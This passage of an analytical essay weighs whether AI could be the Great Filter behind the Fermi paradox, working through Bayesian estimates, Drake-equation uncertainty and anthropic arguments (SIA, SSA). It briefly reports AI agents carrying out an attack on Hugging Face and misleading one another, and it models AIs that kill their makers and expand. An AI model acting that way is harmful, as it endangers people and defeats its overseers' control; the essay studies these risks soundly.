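Inconsistent agents can also correct one another. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number and leaves bias unchanged. With a bias² of 1 and a variance of 4, a single answer has an error-incoherence of 80 per cent. Averaging 32 answers would reduce it to 11 per cent, leaving mostly consistent error. The team points out that an agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo an action and try again. It can still ask for a second opinion before acting. The agents in July checked one another's theories and rejected some of the bad ones, although they also misled one another and sometimes quarrelled.

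An AI could get a far-reaching goal from its makers instead of developing one itself. If they asked it to explore the Galaxy, it could carry on after they had died.

The makers also learn from disasters they survive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned tighter limits on network access, closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning and changes to training. These measures may not work, but AI can be the filter only if similar measures fail on nearly every planet. Makers who survive will probably go on to build more persistent systems. So even if a civilization's first dangerous AI lacks lasting goals, the disaster it causes must also stop every later AI for AI to be the filter.

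### What one planet can tell us

Even if we were sure that Earth's AI would never want to leave, we would know little about AI elsewhere. Suppose we start with no idea what share of civilizations produce an expanding AI and treat every share from none to all as equally likely. After watching n civilizations build advanced AI, none of which expanded, we should put the chance that the next one does at

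1 / (n + 2)

After we have watched one civilization, the chance is still a third, and we haven't finished watching the first. To get the chance down to 7 in a billion, we would have to watch about 140 million civilizations, more than the Galaxy could have produced according to Garrett's figures.

Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to expect AI systems to have weak goals. They argue that very few of the ways a complicated system can behave amount to steadily pursuing a single fixed objective, so building a system that does this should take considerable effort. The same argument would apply to AI built on other planets. But selection can produce very rare things. Evolution produced people who replant their fields after every flood, and developers select for similar persistence when they reward models for finishing tasks.

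Other species might not begin with language models. They could train machines by trial and error to survive in simulated worlds, or copy their own brains into computers, and those machines might have long-term goals from the start. Even on Earth, AI systems have changed quickly. In 2025, Arike and colleagues thought it notable that a model could keep to its goal for 100,000 tokens. A year later, the transcripts of the agents in the Hugging Face attack often ran to many millions of tokens.

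## How the silence should change estimates of AI risk

AI on Earth is weak evidence about AI on other planets, so the silence is almost the only evidence we have of what happened there. It is hard to interpret because we would observe the same silence whether every other civilization had ended quietly or none had ever existed.

### Bad luck or a law?

Suppose, for illustration, that a civilization that builds advanced AI has a 27 per cent chance of a silent outcome and otherwise leaves something that expands. If n such civilizations came before us and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them ended in silence is 0.27ⁿ. This is about 2 per cent for three civilizations and about 2 in a million for ten. For the 100 million in Garrett's optimistic estimate, it is a decimal with about 57 million zeros before the first nonzero digit.

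But nobody knows the true percentage, and it may be the same on every planet. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some law of machine intelligence makes every civilization end in silence. Without such a law, each civilization has an 8.75 per cent chance of ending in silence by accident. The average chance of silence for each civilization is still 27 per cent (20 from the law and 7 from accidents), but the chance that all of them are silent never falls below 20 per cent, however many there are.

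| Earlier civilizations | Chance all are silent, at an independent 27% each | Chance all are silent, with a possible law | Chance that the law exists, if all are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 74% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 20.6% | 97% |
| 3 | 2% | 20.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 2 in a million | 20% | Almost 100% |

The same thing happens with other numbers. If p is the unknown chance of a silent outcome, and all civilizations share it, then

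average of pⁿ ≥ (average of p)ⁿ

For two civilizations, the difference between the two sides of the inequality is the variance of p, which can't be negative. So a long run of silent civilizations is strong evidence against destruction by accident, because some civilizations would have survived, but it is no evidence against a law by which every civilization is destroyed.

The law would have to be almost perfect, though. Someone who treats every value of p from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely should give n silent outcomes in a row a chance of 1/(n + 1). That is about 9 per cent for ten civilizations, but about one in 100 million for 100 million. The silence of a crowded galaxy would therefore be surprising unless we had already thought that a law with practically no exceptions was a serious possibility. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object that such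 explanations make strong claims about the motives or societies of all aliens, when we can't claim to know as much about our own.

### Three possible worlds

There may also have been no earlier civilizations. The next table starts with made-up probabilities for three kinds of world and updates them with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing an empty sky in that world, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent.

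| Kind of world | Before looking | Chance of an empty sky | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other civilizations | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Many, and they leave expanding AI | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Many, and they all end silently | 10% | 1 | 20% |

The silence doubles both the chance that civilizations are common but doomed to end quietly and the chance that we are alone, so the odds between the two are still four to one. More years of silence won't change those odds, because silence is equally likely in both cases.

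Suppose AI has the same tendency everywhere, either to expand or to end silently. Before we looked, the odds in the worlds with many civilizations were five to one in favour of expansion. If we use the same odds for the worlds where we are alone, that 40 per cent splits into about 33 per cent where our AI would expand and 7 per cent where it would end silently. After we observe the silence, these become 67 and 13 per cent, and the worlds where everyone ends silently make up the other 20 per cent. The chance that AI on Earth would expand therefore falls from 83 per cent to 67 per cent.

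That is a fairly small drop, and all of it comes from the possibility that other civilizations existed. If we are alone, the chance is 83 per cent both before and after looking, because no other planet ever had an AI whose absence from the sky could be evidence about ours. An expanding AI could still kill everyone on Earth, even though we see no sign of one in the sky.

The example leaves out civilizations that survive AI and expand with its help. An empty sky is equally strong evidence against them and against AIs that kill their makers and expand. It therefore makes both outcomes a little less likely, but it isn't evidence about which of the two is more likely.

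It also assumes that we would have noticed any expansion, which is too strong because existing surveys can detect so little. If there were a 10 per cent chance of missing it, the three probabilities after looking would be about 73, 9 and 18 per cent.

The result depends much more on the 40 per cent. The forum post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* relies partly on Copernicanism, the rule of thumb that humanity is not special in the universe. Applying that rule strictly would remove the first row of the table, and the absence of visible aliens would then leave only the third. We could stop worrying about an AI that spreads through the Galaxy, but we would have to expect our own civilization to end silently or stay at home for good. We could be more optimistic only if we thought the others had stayed at home without coming to harm.

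### How likely is it that we are alone?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think that even before anyone searched the sky, we should have expected a good chance of being alone. In their view, the Fermi paradox comes from putting single best guesses into the Drake equation, as though we knew the true values.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star produces a civilization, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If each factor is set to its middle value of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations because a few draws produce very crowded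 galaxies, but half of the draws give an expected number below about nine.

As in the earlier calculation with a shared unknown, all the stars in the galaxy share the same nine factors, so if one factor is tiny, it is tiny for every star.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in two ways. They collected published guesses for each factor and recombined them at random, which gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Then they used their own judgement of current scientific knowledge of each factor, and the chances rose to 52 and 38 per cent. In that version, the mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, although the median was 0.32.

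Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how often life begins. Life may start only through a particular chemical accident in a thin film of material under rare conditions, and nobody knows how often that happens. Sandberg and colleagues set a generous median of one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. That leaves about a one in three chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in 10²⁰. Even when they gave all the other factors the most optimistic values in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was 41 per cent.

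They then updated on several kinds of silence. L is again the average number of years for which a civilization stays detectable.

| Evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1 million years |
| No civilization around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 years |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 years |
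| No galaxy-wide energy use in the G-HAT survey | 66% | 54% | 900,000 years |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 1 million years |

The G-HAT row is based on a 50 per cent chance that using a whole galaxy's energy is possible and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance that a given civilization does so. The last row is closest to Hanson's puzzle about expansion and has by far the largest effect.

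A surprising observation changes the most uncertain estimate the most, and for Sandberg and colleagues that is how often life begins. When they account for the silence, the median estimate falls by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, while estimates of L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, barely change. They conclude that the unlikely step is probably behind us, and that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

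The settlement row can't really test for an AI filter, however. It depends on N/L, and L cancels because it is one of the factors multiplied to give N. That leaves the rate at which detectable civilizations appear, and the formula assumes that each one goes on to settle the Galaxy, which excludes any disaster that would stop them. The range for L starts at 100 years and the range for the share of intelligent species that become detectable starts at 1 per cent, so the model also excludes a law that destroys all but a few in a billion. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the share that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past covered less than about seven powers of ten.

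Sandberg and colleagues are most convincing about the starting odds. Suppose we accept their 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, and assign a twentieth of the remainder, 2.4 per cent, to a law that silences every civilization. If an empty sky rules out everything except these two possibilities, the chance of the law rises to only about 4 per cent. Garrett's figure of 100 million civilizations comes from the kind of single best guess that Sandberg and colleagues criticize, and without it there is much less silence to explain.

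(They also consider the possibility that searches fail to recognize aliens. Independent mistakes make little difference, because a large number of searches would all have to go wrong. A blind spot that affects every search matters more, just as a law matters more than accidents.)

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Katja Grace argues for very different odds using the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers in your situation exist.

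*SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* explains the self-indication assumption (SIA) with a coin toss. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails, or two if it lands heads. You know this, and you know that you exist. According to SIA, heads is twice as likely as tails, because it gives two people who could be you.

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from a group of observers, called the reference class, in whichever world is real. The number of people in that world doesn't matter by itself, so heads and tails remain equally likely. But SSA gives more weight to worlds in which people in your position are a large share of the class. In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace describes this as giving more weight to worlds with a high ratio of people you might be to people you know you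 are not.

SSA leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born, and that the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance that a random person is among the first 200 billion is 100 per cent in the short future and 0.1 per cent in the long one. Knowing that we are among them therefore makes the short future 1,000 times as likely as the long one. SIA cancels this shift exactly, because the long future has 1,000 times as many people.

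But SIA also produces a doomsday argument when there is a Great Filter. Grace imagines three planets and three stages of life, with our own stage in the middle. Only one planet reaches the last stage. The filter is equally likely to be in any of three places, which gives three possible worlds with different numbers of planets at each stage. The last two columns show the chance of each world under SIA and SSA. The reference class for SSA includes all three stages.

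| Where the filter is | Planets at the early stage | Planets at our stage | Planets at the last stage | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 35% |
| Between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 21% |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 45% |

Under SIA, only the number of planets at our stage matters, so the odds are 1 to 1 to 3. As Grace points out, the last figure would be enormous with a realistic number of planets. A later filter adds civilizations at our stage, whereas a longer future for humanity adds people who live later than we do. SIA therefore favours the late filter, with no opposing effect to cancel.

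Grace argues in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, that we should expect larger future filters under either rule, and under a third that usually gives similar results to SIA. Under SSA, the size of the effect depends on the reference class. If the class in the example contained only observers at our stage, each world would keep its original one-in-three chance.

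SIA greatly changes the estimates for the three possible worlds from earlier. Suppose the third kind of world, where civilizations are common and all end silently, has 1,000 civilizations at our stage. We multiply its 10 per cent by 1,000 and leave the 40 per cent for being alone unchanged. The chance that we live in the third kind of world then rises from 20 per cent to 99.6 per cent. SIA would also overwhelm the uncertainty about the origin of life that Sandberg and colleagues rely on, because worlds where life hardly ever begins have so few observers.

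In *Very Bad News*, Hanson wrote that the argument had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and made him far more eager to improve refuges. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* argued that the reasoning contained a mistake, but the objection was later withdrawn.

The arithmetic seems sound if we accept SIA, so the dispute is about SIA. In Bostrom's best-known objection, physicists are choosing between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. They plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, since by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Few people find that reasonable, but the argument for a late filter relies on the same reasoning. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* uses this reasoning to argue that life travels between stars, which would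 make living planets common. It concludes that either the filter is ahead of us or many alien civilizations are hiding nearby.

### A smaller danger from expanding AI

SIA makes silent disasters more likely and expanding AI less likely. If AI from Earth is going to take over the reachable universe, the filter must be early, which leaves very few observers like us. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace points out that SIA makes that scenario less likely by the same factor as the extra early filtering the scenario requires.

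In the example with 1,000 silent civilizations, the chance that AI on Earth would expand was 67 per cent after accounting for the silent sky. With SIA, it falls to about 0.3 per cent. A commenter on Grace's summary of her thesis concludes that AI should become a lower priority relative to other existential risks.

That is true only of AI that expands. A war started by AI, or a takeover by machines that then break down, would be a silent late filter like any other, and SIA makes it more likely. So the title of Grace's post is misleading if we take it to cover every danger from AI. But SIA makes engineered diseases and permanent world governments more likely by just as much, if they stop civilizations equally reliably, so we can't use it to work out which silent disaster to expect.

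SSA supports opposite conclusions depending on whether AIs count as observers. Suppose an expanding AI would produce vast numbers of thinking machines. If they belong in our reference class, we would be extremely unlikely to find ourselves among the few humans who came before them, so Grace thinks we should strongly expect no such expansion. If they don't, an AI takeover would be the end of people like us, and the doomsday argument makes it more likely. I don't see how to choose the right class without already having a view about machine minds.

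### Fast ships and short futures

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, work out what SIA implies for a universe where some civilizations expand from galaxy to galaxy. Their civilizations spread as spheres, much like Hanson's grabby ones, and the model has three unknowns:

- γ is the rate at which civilizations at humanity's stage appear.
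- q is the share of them that go on to expand.
- v is the speed at which they expand, as a fraction of the speed of light.

They assume that appearances are random and independent, that the expanders all travel at about the same speed, and that an expansion stops only when it meets another or when the growth of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. The share of space that is still empty today is then

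e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe and of planet formation. Since we live in an empty region, the number of civilizations in our position is proportional to γ times this share.

They treat every power of ten for γ as equally likely over an enormous range, which means that its prior probability density is proportional to 1/γ. SIA multiplies this by the number of civilizations like ours, and the two γs cancel. Only e^(−γqv³s) is left, and adding it up over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s). So whatever probabilities someone starts with for q and v, SIA changes them like this:

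- P(q) becomes P(q)/q
- P(v) becomes P(v)/v³

Both then need rescaling to add up to 1. If q is half as large, twice as many civilizations can reach our stage before the expanders fill the universe, and SIA gives more weight to the world with more civilizations at our stage.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of civilizations expand or that only one in 200 does. With SIA, the chance of the lower figure becomes 99 per cent. The effect on estimates of speed is stronger. In Olson and Ord's example, someone split evenly between a maximum speed of one-tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light should become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed.

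If a civilization has to pass several independent dangers before it expands, SIA lowers the chance of surviving each of them in the same way. Olson and Ord conclude that it raises every universal risk of extinction. But q counts any expansion, including one by an AI that has killed its makers, so SIA lowers the chance of that as well. Here are two equally likely worlds:

| Outcome | World A | World B | Average before SIA | Average after SIA |
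|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers expand | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| AI kills its makers and expands | 40% | 4% | 22% | 7.3% |
| Silent end | 50% | 95% | 72.5% | 90.9% |

World A has a q of 50 per cent and world B a q of 5 per cent, so the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes world B ten times as likely as world A. The danger from expanding AI falls by two-thirds, as Grace argued, but so does the chance of a good outcome.

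If astronomers searched the universe for expanding civilizations and found none, the estimate of q, our chance of survival, would not change in the model. An empty survey would show that expanding civilizations are rare, but not whether this is because few civilizations reach our stage or because few of those go on to expand. It would change only the estimate of how fast they expand. SIA makes slow expansion with many civilizations more probable, and we would see slow expansions long before they reached us, so finding none would shift the estimate back towards faster expansion.

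If the survey would have noticed a share F of the visible expansions but found none, P(v) becomes P(v)/(v³ + F(1 − v³)). For the person choosing between a tenth and nine-tenths of the speed of light, finding nothing would reduce the 99.9 per cent to about 88 per cent if F were 10 per cent, and to the original 50 per cent if the survey were perfect. Olson and Ord don't estimate F for the searches astronomers have already done, but it must be small, since G-HAT covered only fairly nearby galaxies.

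The estimate of q would return to its original value only if humanity began to expand across the universe, which would be too late to help us plan.

These predictions can also be used to test SIA. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, calculated that under SIA the chance of at least one expansion being visible in our sky is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is 87.5 per cent at half the speed of light and 99.9 per cent at a tenth. Engineers may be able to test SIA sooner, because its prediction about speed will look wrong if very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical. Olson and Ord say that this would also make its gloomy prediction about our survival less credible.

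### Are we simulated?

Anyone who uses SIA to predict a late filter should also, if they apply it consistently, conclude that we are living in a computer simulation. A comment on *Very Bad News* notes that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom largely dismissed the late-filter prediction for this reason.

A civilization that had spread through many galaxies, or an AI that had replaced one, might run detailed simulations of the past. If the simulated people had experiences like ours, SIA would count them too. Suppose that in one possible world the filter is late, and 100 million civilizations in the galaxy reach our stage with 10 billion people each, for a total of 10¹⁸ observers like us. In a second possible world, only we reach this stage, but our descendants expand and simulate 10²⁰ people who believe they live in our time. SIA favours the second world by 100 to 1, and in that world only one in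 10 billion of the people with our experiences is real.

Grace counts only people on real planets, which leaves out people in simulations. Once we include them, SIA favours a universe where somebody survives long enough to run simulations over one where everybody dies early. We can then infer little from SIA about where the filter is in the world outside the simulations.

The possibility that we are simulated doesn't fully remove the argument for a late filter. If we assume that we are not simulated, the argument applies in full. Someone deciding what to do about AI might well make that assumption, since a decision that affects a real future matters much more than one inside a simulation. If we are simulated, our prospects may not be better either. Simulating an early civilization takes far less computing power than simulating one that has filled its galaxy, so most simulations might stop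 before they got that far.

I think the simulation reply mostly shows that SIA is a weak basis for conclusions here. Given the same evidence about AI and the same lack of any sign of aliens, SIA can make a late filter nearly certain or leave us with almost no opinion, depending on whether computers can produce experiences like ours.

### When one danger makes another less likely

Stuart Armstrong connected AI and the filter without any rule about observers in one paragraph in 2014, in *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard*. He argued that AI, once built, could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must strike before then. If AI is easy to build, we could be about to build it, so the filter must lie in our past. The only alternative he allowed was that AI is hard to build.

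"Hard" here has to mean hard for nearly every civilization. One commenter suggested that if many species reached our stage, at least a few would have brains that were easy to scan and copy into a computer, so they would have AI without needing to invent it. AI on Earth has also advanced a great deal since 2014. If it keeps advancing until machines can cross space, that will be evidence for an early filter under Armstrong's argument, but it would not reassure us about what the machines might do to us.

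Other comments questioned whether those were the only two options. AI might be able to colonize the universe but not want to. Hanson's objection to an AI filter also depends on a premise about AI's goals. Or species might usually die out just before they build AI. If AI were 50 years away, that would suggest that humanity had less than 50 years left. Someone replied that civilizations would discover technologies in different orders, so a fatal invention would have to come directly before superintelligence on nearly every planet. Another commenter thought Armstrong's conclusion was too strong because any Great Filter implies a surprise somewhere, which might be that we have misunderstood astrophysics.

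Because a civilisation could die out just before it builds AI, worrying about AI can give us reason to worry about another danger too. Take the three possible worlds again, but let the 10 per cent stand for worlds where some other danger kills everyone before they build AI. If we were sure that AI would otherwise expand, an empty sky would double the chance of that other danger to 20 per cent. If AI would never leave its planet, the sky would be just as empty without the other danger, so we would have less reason to suspect it.

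Another late filter would also leave fewer civilizations for AI to destroy. Suppose expanding AI would kill half of the civilizations that built it. If something else killed 90 per cent of civilizations before they could build it, AI would kill only 5 per cent of the original total. James Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one*, published in the journal Foresight, examines the idea that AI risk and other late filters can offset each other.

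AI might even protect its makers from an unknown late filter. If that filter killed 99 in 100 civilizations, while superintelligence killed half of those that built it and made the rest safe, building superintelligence would raise a civilization's chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Then the silence would be a reason to build AI sooner, despite the extreme danger of doing so.

But others would have had the same option. If even a small share of Garrett's 100 million civilizations had built superintelligence in time, some of the survivors, or some of the AIs that killed their makers, should have expanded. If there is a late filter strong enough to empty the Galaxy, AI almost never arrives in time to prevent it, or doesn't help when it does.
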